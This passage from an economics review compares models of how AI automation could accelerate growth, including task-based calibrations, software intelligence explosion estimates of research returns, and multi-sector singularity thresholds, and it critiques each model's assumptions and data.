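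f(i) = (1 − i)^μ / (1 + μ₀(1 − i)^μ) + f̄.

The parameters μ and μ₀ determine how steeply difficulty rises along the list of tasks, and f̄ determines what happens at the end of the list. As ideas accumulate and wages rise, firms automate tasks further along the list.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.3 | earlier research on capital and labour |
| Machines' lead over labour | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year | private business or computer manufacturing |
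| Effect of ideas on machines, θₖ | 4.13 or 9.96 | chosen to match that lead |
| Effect of ideas on people, θₕ | 0.5 | assumes people improve by 0.5% a year |
| Growth of ideas in 2020 | 1% a year | chosen starting point |
| Growth of Z | −0.6% a year, fading to zero | historical accounting |
| Population growth | 1% a year | set in advance |
| Investment | 20% of output | set in advance |
| Depreciation | 5% of capital a year | set in advance |

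In this model, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy. Automating factories therefore automates laboratories to the same extent, and AI cannot take over research before everything else. People who expect an explosion usually expect AI to take over research first, so the model's assumptions exclude their scenario.

### Two scenarios and three endings

The two values for machines' lead represent two scenarios: one in which AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and one in which machines everywhere improve relative to people as quickly as they did in computer manufacturing. The table gives income relative to an economy whose growth stays at its initial trend.

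| | As in private business | As in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth around 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income around 2040 | 3% above trend | 2.4 times trend |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

In the private-business scenario, people would hardly notice the acceleration in their incomes, even after four decades of AI. Jones and Tonetti put growth at only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Their income figures suggest that growth reaches that rate sooner, because a gain of 13 per cent by 2060 requires growth of around 2.5 per cent by then. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

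Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu forecast less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his inputs and got 0.7. The private-business scenario, in which the growth rate rises by about 0.2 points in 20 years, is closer to Acemoglu's forecast.

Some of this modest acceleration may have nothing to do with AI. The catch-all term Z initially lowers growth by 0.6 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti let this drag fade slowly to zero. When capital's share is stable, growth in income per person equals g_Z + g_h + x/(1 − σ). Without the drag, and with the automation rate still at 1.7 per cent, growth would be 0.5 + 1.7/0.7, or 2.9 per cent. The simulated economy doesn't grow that fast until about 2080. The end of an unexplained drag could therefore account for much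 of the acceleration, which Jones and Tonetti attribute to a rising automation rate.

The computing scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, roughly twice the American economy's past rate, so its dates depend on an acceleration that had not happened by then. It applies only the computer industry's faster improvement of machines to the whole economy, not the industry's full productivity growth of 12.8 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti attribute up to 9 points of that growth to the category for people and everything else.

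Each scenario has three versions, which differ in how many tasks people end up doing. In the first, machines eventually do everything, capital receives all income and growth explodes. In the second, people always do 3 per cent of the tasks. Those tasks become the economy's bottleneck, so capital's share of income falls to zero and growth drops to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles at a little over a third.

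All three versions fit the same history, so past data can't show which is right. In the private-business scenario, though, their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, which supports using the model for medium-term forecasts. A forecaster can estimate income in 2060 without knowing whether tasks such as running a kindergarten will ever be automated, provided that the past rate of automation is a good guide to the next few decades.

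### Feedback strength

Whether the baseline explodes depends on its feedback strength, Φ. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent. Research spending rises with it, and since r is one third, the stock of ideas eventually grows by 0.33 per cent. In the private-business scenario, each extra 1 per cent of ideas raises output by about 2.9 per cent, by improving machines and people, moving more tasks to machines and paying for more capital. Multiplying the two gives a Φ of 0.95, so the original 1 per cent rise in output produces another 0.95 per cent.

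The general formula is

Φ = r × (θₕ + θₖ × s/(1 − s)),

where s is the long-run capital share. In the computing scenario Φ is 2.06, so every round of extra output is about twice the size of the last and growth explodes. With Φ at 0.95 each round is slightly smaller, and growth settles at a steady rate of

Φn/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1 per cent, that steady rate is 19 per cent a year. The "slow" scenario is therefore slow only in getting there. The destination is also very sensitive to Φ, since the same formula gives 9 per cent when Φ is 0.90 and 49 per cent when it is 0.98. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to choose between those.

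Version 0.4 most likely has the values of μ and μ₀ swapped by mistake. The calibration lists μ as 3.46 and μ₀ as 3.93. The long-run capital share should equal 1/(μ(1 − σ)), which is 0.41 when μ is 3.46, but Jones and Tonetti state 0.36. A μ of 3.93 gives 0.36 and reproduces both of their values for Φ. With a capital share of 0.41, Φ in the private-business scenario would be about 1.13, and the economy would explode instead of settling down.

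Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from data, which is to divide g_h + x/(1 − σ) by the growth rate of total output. For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. An automation rate of 4 per cent, as in computing, gives about 2. A higher σ would also raise Φ. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate for private business is twice the true rate, Φ is only about 0.6 and long-run growth about 1.3 per cent, so the doubtful measurement affects the forecast as much as the history.

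For an explosive economy, they estimate the time until income becomes infinite as

1/((Φ − 1)g),

where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 2.06 and g at 4.2 per cent, that is about 23 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40. The shortcut treats the economy as a single quantity whose feedback works at full strength from the first day, whereas in the simulation people still do about a fifth of the tasks at the start, and those tasks hold back output until machines take them over.

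### How the forecast changed between versions

Other sets of results came before and after version 0.4. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a slide deck for a conference on 9 January, used σ = 0.5 and included only the scenario based on private business. In a talk in May, Jones updated both scenarios and renamed the faster one "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| | January slides | Version 0.4, March | May slides |
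|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | not given |
| Machines' lead, private business | 6.2 points | 3.6 points | not given |
| Growth lost by freezing automation | 134% | 87% | not given |
| Φ, historical scenario | 1.40 | 0.95 | not given |
| Income above trend in 2040, historical scenario | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060, historical scenario | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, computing scenario | no such scenario | 9.6% | 13.0% |

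Jones and Tonetti's February abstract still gave gains of 4 and 19 per cent. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of their talk that month, reported that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything. The rough formula in the January slides gave a similar answer, 178 years.

Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered σ again in at least one later version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July post by a critic who expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, discusses a version with σ = 0.2 and the same 13 per cent for the faster scenario. In August, Conversable Economist described a calculation from Jones's published essay in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, now half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. The ceiling formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. Neither account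 includes a new value for Φ.

The historical scenario's forecast for 2060 changed by only a few percentage points across the versions, but its long-run forecast went from explosive growth in January to a steady growth rate in March. The forecasts for the next few decades are stable largely because every version starts from the same record of slow automation. If AI is already automating tasks much faster than that, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 won't correct the forecasts.

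### When computing power sets the pace

All these results depend on people remaining essential for a long time. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives a limit on growth without that assumption. In his model, AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Some of this work is a bottleneck, meaning that growth would stall without it, and the rest is supplementary. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, including science. Some people may still do supplementary work, but their share of total income falls towards zero.

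Growth does not explode, because machines still need chips to run on. Output eventually grows in line with computing power, so research can expand only as fast as computing power does. If each chip does a fixed amount of research, technology eventually grows r times as fast as computing power. If r is one third and computing power grows by 30 per cent a year, technology grows by 10 per cent a year. If chip production then slows and computing power grows by only 3 per cent a year, technological growth falls to 1 per cent.

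Restrepo's economy can therefore grow much faster than Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario while chip production is booming, and more slowly once the boom ends. Removing every human bottleneck raises the limit on growth, which then depends on how fast the chip industry adds computing power. This limit holds only if research does not itself speed up the growth of computing power. If AI researchers can keep finding ways to do more research on the same chips, research again speeds up further research, even without new chip factories.

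## Software-only models that predict rapid acceleration

Restrepo's limit on growth assumes that each chip does a fixed amount of research, but AI companies get more work out of the same chips every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of language model performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, and better software much of the rest.

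Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such gains could turn into a runaway loop once AI systems can do all of AI development, from formulating a research question to testing the finished system. Chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can start using better software almost immediately.

The AI workforce would also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies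 employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system costs about as much to run as today's systems and that no computing power is set aside for paying customers.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

The basic model leaves out limits on chips and data. In it, AI systems do all the research, and research effort is proportional to the quality of AI software, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

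The proportionality is easy to justify for software that lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. Better software can also make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable system. Chan and colleagues assume that capability gains raise the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, although they call this "potentially questionable".

When software doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

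Jones and Tonetti set r at one third for the whole economy. At that value, a fully automated software loop would slow down. The prediction of rapid acceleration therefore requires evidence that software research has much higher returns than research in general.

### Estimating r from published papers

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The rough value of 5 for chips came from the same calculation.

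In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They measure research effort by counting the papers published in each field in the OpenAlex catalogue. They measure software quality by how much less computation newer methods need to train a model to the same performance. For example, if 2025 methods need a third of the computation that 2024 methods needed, software quality has tripled.

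They have only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a figure for every year, so they use Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible parameter values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models, the range that contains r with 90 per cent probability if the statistical model is right, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the loop could slow down in either field.

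Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research effort that includes computing power. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of two thirds, based on the company's research budget, so effort grew a little over threefold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96.

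The difference between 0.96 and 1 means very little by itself, because r would be about 1.09 if training efficiency had improved 3.5-fold a year. But the second method, which was meant to correct the weaknesses of paper counts, does not support the high value for language models based on those counts.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Every doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

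The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency doubles through software alone. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation slightly overestimates the time needed, because the pace already rises during the first doubling. Solving the equation exactly gives about 15 months.

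The 17 months to a tenfold speed-up begin when AI takes over all of AI research, so the calculation does not predict when the explosion will happen. It also cannot hold for much longer, because if each doubling kept taking 76 per cent as long as the last, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

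Another weakness is that r, the ratio of λ to β, determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and changes λ and β together. Its second and third rows apply the same method to illustrative values.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
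| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 |

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that twice as many researchers working at the same time make 2.6 times as many discoveries, although one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of this kind unrealistic. They explain that there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is still about right. The ratio may be about right, but the 17-month figure depends on the separate values. With the same r and a more ordinary λ, the tenfold speed-up could easily take two to four years.

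### How large an explosion could be

A model of this kind also needs a starting speed and an end point. Davidson and Houlden add both in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They run the model many times, each time drawing a random value from a range for each of three inputs.

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 to 32 times |
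| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Improvement still possible before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

Millions of AI researchers would presumably work faster than today's few thousand people, but the 17-month calculation starts from today's pace. With an initial speed-up, software can progress a great deal in a year even if r is below 1, although such an r rules out lasting acceleration. Suppose that software progress becomes eight times as fast on the first day, so that the first doubling takes 17 days instead of 4.5 months. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last. The first year still contains more than eight doublings, about as many as three years at today's pace.

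The range for r is centred on 1.2 and comes from a series of judgements. Davidson started from an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. He doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. He then made several reductions, partly because researchers in a software-only explosion would not have a growing supply of chips. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, so judging one or two of them differently could move the estimate to the other side of the threshold.

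The limit on software improvement matters most for the largest explosions. Since no software can improve forever, r must eventually fall below 1. In the 17-month calculation, software improves about 370-fold, or less than three factors of ten, before progress is ten times as fast. Even the lowest limit in the table is well above that. Davidson and Houlden set their range for the limit by asking various people how far AI could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In a reply to readers, one of the two conceded that the uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

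Overall, Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent to more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about 20 per cent to more than ten years of progress happening in that time. They count years at the recent pace of AI progress, which includes the contribution of additional chips, so software alone would have to make up for the lack of new chips.

These probabilities apply once AI research is fully automated, and they reflect what Davidson and Houlden believe about the inputs. The model is useful because they have to state those beliefs and can see what follows from them, but running it thousands of times can't make the input ranges any better founded.

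### How well the estimates hold up

The works that predict acceleration share much of their evidence. Chan's co-authors include Eth and Davidson, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their agreement shows that prominent people take the possibility seriously, but it does not amount to several independent measurements of r.

The most damaging doubt is about the data, which come from a period when researchers' computing power was growing very fast while they improved AI software. Some software improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and relatively small ones with little. An estimate based on paper counts attributes such gains to the researchers, even though bigger computers made them possible. Chan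 and colleagues accept that this would make r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. In one simple version by Ho and Whitfill, holding experimental compute fixed cuts every estimate by two thirds, to below 1.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers might find ways around the shortage. Better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, small experiments may become a better guide to large systems, and some advances need no experiments at all. All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it would raise r. An estimate from a period when computing power was growing can't settle the question, because researchers then had less need for workarounds.

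Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and it is also unclear whether this is the right measure. The loop requires better software to produce more research, and the link is exact only for improvements that let a company run more copies of the same system. Nobody knows whether improvements in training efficiency have similar returns. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

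This objection can also imply a higher r, because if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a more capable AI system may be worth far more than the model assumes. But if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably have grown more slowly, which would lower r. The disagreement is partly about what the model should measure, so more data on training efficiency would not resolve it.

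Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, too. They leave out much of the work of people who train models, and they miss ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision. But counting vision papers as language research would add a lot of irrelevant work. Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's measure as the number of unique authors, but that would have similar gaps.

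Leaving researchers out of the count does not bias r if their numbers grow as fast as those of the researchers counted. But the estimate based on OpenAI leaves out academic research, which Ho and Whitfill think has grown more slowly than research at the companies. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. They also mention the counterargument that outside ideas may contribute little, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models until a company tries them.

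The measure of software also has problems. Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but they consider the evidence for this weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress in a way that an average rate hides. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and this omission would tend to make r too low. The errors go in both directions and few have a known size, so adding them up doesn't produce a better estimate. Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and now need controlled experiments.

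Even with a correct r, the model leaves out the time it takes to train a new system. It assumes that every improvement adds to the workforce immediately, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. By the end of the 17-month calculation, software doubles about every two weeks, so a system that took three months to train would be more than six doublings out of date when it was finished.

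Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both this delay and the cost of experiments. Developers can keep improving a system after its initial training instead of starting again, and more efficient training methods let them reach a given level of capability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go. If developers still had to train a new system from scratch every three months, the feedback loop could complete only about six rounds in 17 months, however high r was.

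## Singularity models that contain several bottlenecks

Software-only models leave out most of the economy, including research on better chips and the use of AI income to buy more chips. Adding these activities introduces new bottlenecks, since some chip research needs people, but it also gives AI more ways to speed up its own progress. A fuller model can therefore predict either more or less explosive growth than a software-only model.

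Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a singularity model with several bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their headline simulation, which has no bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find separately that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

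### Two fields that help each other

Better chips help companies develop better AI, which can help them design better chips. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a January draft of the same paper, gives the example of AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges the components on a chip. Google has reportedly used it for every generation of its own AI chips since 2020.

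The draft has a two-sector example, in which S is the quality of software and H the quality of hardware:

dS/dt = S^(1−β_S) × H^φ_S

dH/dt = H^(1−β_H) × S^φ_H

Each field now has its own β. The exponent φ_S measures how much improvements in hardware help software research, and φ_H measures how much improvements in software help hardware research.

Suppose that both β exponents are 0.5. Without spillovers, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the rate of software discoveries by 0.5 per cent, so percentage growth slows. If both spillovers are 0.6 and both technologies improve by 1 per cent, the rate of discoveries in each field rises by 0.5 + 0.6, or 1.1 per cent. That is more than the technology itself improved, so growth accelerates, even though ideas are getting harder to find in both fields. With spillovers of 0.4, the total is 0.9 per cent and growth slows.

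For a larger network, Davidson and colleagues put all these exponents into a matrix with one row and one column for each field. Growth explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. This means that some combination of improvements, which needn't be equal across fields, raises the rate of discovery in every field by a larger percentage than it raised that field's technology.

With two fields and diminishing returns in both, the condition becomes

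φ_S × φ_H > β_S × β_H.

Because the spillovers are multiplied together, a strong one can make up for a weak one, but not for one that is zero. If better AI did nothing for chip design, φ_H would be zero, and there would be no feedback loop between AI software and chips, no matter how much chips helped software.

### Output that pays for research

The model also contains an economic feedback loop, in which a richer economy spends more on research and on the machines that do it. In modern economies, higher output leads to more machines but not more people, so a research task becomes part of the loop when a machine takes it over.

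According to the January draft, the cost of building a leading AI model has risen roughly tenfold every two years for the past six years. If that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1 per cent of American GDP. Davidson and colleagues think spending is unlikely to keep rising at that pace unless AI makes the economy larger.

With today's level of automation, the loop is weak. In a simple version with one research sector, growth explodes if λ, here the exponent on capital in research, exceeds β times labour's share of income. The draft uses 0.1 for λ, 3.4 for β and 0.6 for labour's share, so λ would have to be about 20 times larger to reach the threshold of 2.04.

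The full model has three kinds of research: software, hardware and everything else. A fourth sector produces goods and services. AI workers are the product of the number of chips and the quality of software, and they do a fixed share of the tasks in each sector. Growth explodes if

f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + (r_A / labour's share) f_A > 1.

Here f is the automated share and r is the returns to research effort. The subscripts Y, S, H and A stand for production, software research, hardware research and general research. Each term measures the feedback through one sector. If machines did everything in production, f_Y would be 1 and the economy would already be at the threshold, because a given percentage increase in machines would raise the output that pays for machines by the same percentage.

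### Thirteen per cent

The January draft uses an r of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. Dividing 0.32 by labour's share gives a weight of 0.53. The table applies the condition to two cases. The last column is an illustrative calculation that applies the January figures to the case that the later paper simulates.

| Sector | Weight | Feedback with 13.3% automated everywhere | Feedback with all software research and 5% of the rest automated |
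|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 7.53 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the economy crosses the threshold for explosive growth when that share reaches about 13 per cent. Automating the first 8 per cent of tasks only doubles the long-run growth rate.

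Hardware provides two thirds of the feedback in the 13 per cent case. Its r of 5 comes from the history of Moore's Law, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that transistors may be close to their physical limits. If r for hardware fell to 1, the threshold would rise to 28 per cent, which is still low but more than double the headline figure.

The other values of r have weaknesses too. The software figure comes from chess programs and computer vision, neither of which is frontier AI research. The general research figure covers the whole economy, including the software and hardware progress that the model counts separately. All the figures also describe human researchers. As a profession grows, it may have to recruit less able people, which would lower its measured returns. AI copies would not have this problem, so their returns might be higher.

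*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, states that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the impact of automating a task in final goods production, but the condition in the January draft gives a ratio of five. Ten is roughly the ratio between hardware and general research, so the column may give that ratio by mistake.

### Six years to a singularity

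The software-only models need an r above 1 for an explosion. In the six-year case, automating only 5 per cent of the rest of the economy adds about 0.33 to the feedback, so an r above 0.67 for software is enough. Three quarters of that addition comes from hardware research. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for OpenAI is slightly too low for an explosion in software alone, but it would easily meet this weaker condition.

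This fits the judgements in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a non-mathematical forerunner that drew on Halperin and Houlden's unpublished work. It put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. The figure was about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for the production of more chips.

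According to the column, an economy only slightly above the threshold may take many decades to reach infinite output. The simulation's date within six years depends on full automation of software research, which puts the economy well above the threshold. The timing of that automation is an assumption of the simulation, and the column calls the exercise "back-of-the-envelope".

The paper's treatment of bottlenecks has changed. The project began as *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025). The January draft leaves out bottlenecks and does not model the speed of automation. The later working paper adds the six-year simulation and the finding that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks. The 13 per cent threshold appears in both the January draft and the column.

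### The same economy with σ below 1

Both headline numbers are based on the assumption that σ is exactly 1, which means that no task can cap output. AI workers who do 13 per cent of the tasks account for 13 per cent of output, however many there are. In the January draft, the threshold rises only from 13 to 14 per cent if a tenth of production depends on a fixed resource, such as land.

With σ below 1, the contribution of AI workers shrinks as their number grows, an effect Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". The table illustrates how strong this effect can be when σ is 0.5. It gives the percentage by which output rises when the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent.

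| AI workers multiplied by | AI does 13% of tasks | AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.00015 | 0.009 |

At 13 per cent automation, the feedback starts at the threshold of 1 and falls to about 0.1 once there are ten times as many AI workers, so the explosion ends almost immediately. At 90 per cent, the feedback stays above the threshold until the number of AI workers has multiplied by between 10 and 100. The economy would grow a great deal in the meantime, but the remaining human tasks would eventually stop the acceleration.

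These calculations keep the list of automated tasks fixed. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, each one raises the contribution of AI workers again. Davidson and colleagues show that automation can offset the dampening from bottlenecks if it is fast enough. The figures of 13 per cent and six years still assume σ = 1.

### Two limits on AI research

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, works out the necessary speed for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He keeps the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed, as in the software-only models, but treats research as many tasks, with σ below 1.

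Like Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli doubts that any number of copies of a mediocre researcher could replace an excellent one. He therefore separates progress in "efficiency," the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already perform, from progress in "capability," the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

These meanings differ slightly from the ordinary ones. If an AI system writes better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency, because coding was already on the system's list of tasks. In his model, quantity can still make up for quality within a task, but no longer across research as a whole.

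Research effort faces two limits. One is the size of the workforce:

research effort ≤ human researchers + AI workers,

where one AI worker is the amount of AI that does as much as one person. With a fixed stock of chips, only greater efficiency can increase the number of AI workers. The other limit comes from the tasks that only people can do:

research effort ≤ human researchers / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ)).

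This is the earlier ceiling formula for researchers who can move freely between tasks.

Greater efficiency raises the first limit, and greater capability raises the second. If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce becomes vast, but research is held up by the tasks that only people can do, as Baumol would expect. If only capability improves, AI can do almost every task, but the same AI workforce is spread over more and more of them. The limit that rises more slowly eventually determines research effort, so an explosion requires rapid progress in both efficiency and capability.

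Suppose that each doubling of technology multiplies efficiency by 2^η and divides the human-only share by 2^μ. Growth explodes if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1, with software progress measured differently. The capability condition is new and sets a minimum speed at which human tasks must disappear.

For example, suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5. Each doubling of technology makes further progress twice as hard, so research effort must more than double for growth to speed up. If AI automates 20 per cent of the remaining human tasks with each doubling, the second limit rises by a factor of only 1.56, and growth slows down. If AI automates 40 per cent, the limit rises by a factor of 2.78, and growth speeds up as long as efficiency keeps pace; the dividing line is about 29 per cent.

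### Fixed and shrinking bottlenecks

Aghion and colleagues found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year gives steady growth. Tadepalli's model seems to describe the same process but produces explosive growth, because the pace of automation depends on technology. Better technology allows AI to take over more tasks, so automation speeds up whenever technological progress does.

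The next table compares the possibilities when σ is below 1, β is positive, the number of researchers is constant and there are plenty of AI workers.

| Share of research only people can do | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|
| Stops shrinking at some level above zero | Falls towards zero |
| Shrinks by a constant fraction every year | Settles at a steady rate |
| Shrinks by a constant fraction with each doubling of technology, but too slowly | Falls towards zero |
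| Shrinks by a constant fraction with each doubling of technology, and fast enough | Explodes |

In the last case, people remain essential throughout because AI never does quite 100 per cent of research. Growth still explodes, because the share of research that people do shrinks faster than new ideas become harder to find. So the existence of tasks that only people can do today doesn't rule out an explosion. For the weak-link argument to hold, some of those tasks must stay human or be automated too slowly for growth to explode.

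The explosive case also depends on the demanding assumption that each doubling of technology removes the same fraction of human work forever. The last few tasks may be harder to automate than earlier ones. If 1 per cent of research always needed people, growth would eventually slow down and there would be no infinite explosion. Research effort could still rise before then by a factor of up to 720 with σ at 0.3, or 10,000 with σ at 0.5.

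Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute. In his model, chips only run AI researchers, who need no additional chips to test their ideas. If experiments are essential and need a certain number of chips, a fixed stock of chips is a bottleneck that automating more tasks will not ease.

### How close the two conditions are

Tadepalli estimates both conditions by comparing recent growth rates. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and he estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold of 1.

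Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and the date on which AI learned to do each one. Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

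He turns this into a rate of automation in three steps:

1. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which an explosion on fixed chips would not have.
2. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. With his central value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work.
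3. He divides the resulting rate by the growth of research staff and by 1 − σ, with σ at 0.61.

By this method, software progress alone would eliminate a little over two thirds of the remaining human-only work each year. The returns for capability are 3.45, far above the threshold.

Tadepalli then draws 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
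|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise one. A firmer result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws.

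Efficiency is also the quantity that researchers measure least well. Tadepalli gives half the weight in his estimate to falling prices for running AI at a given level of performance, which imply returns of about 1.36. He gives one sixth to another of his four sources, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale and implies returns of about 0.1. That source should arguably get more weight in a world without additional chips, but it measures the efficiency of training, while the model's input is the efficiency of running AI workers.

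σ accounts for only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, although it dominated the ceiling calculations, because it enters only the capability condition, which usually holds by a wide margin. If σ falls from 0.61 to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the returns for capability fall from 3.45 to about 1.9. Even at σ = 0, where no task can make up for any other, they are about 1.35.

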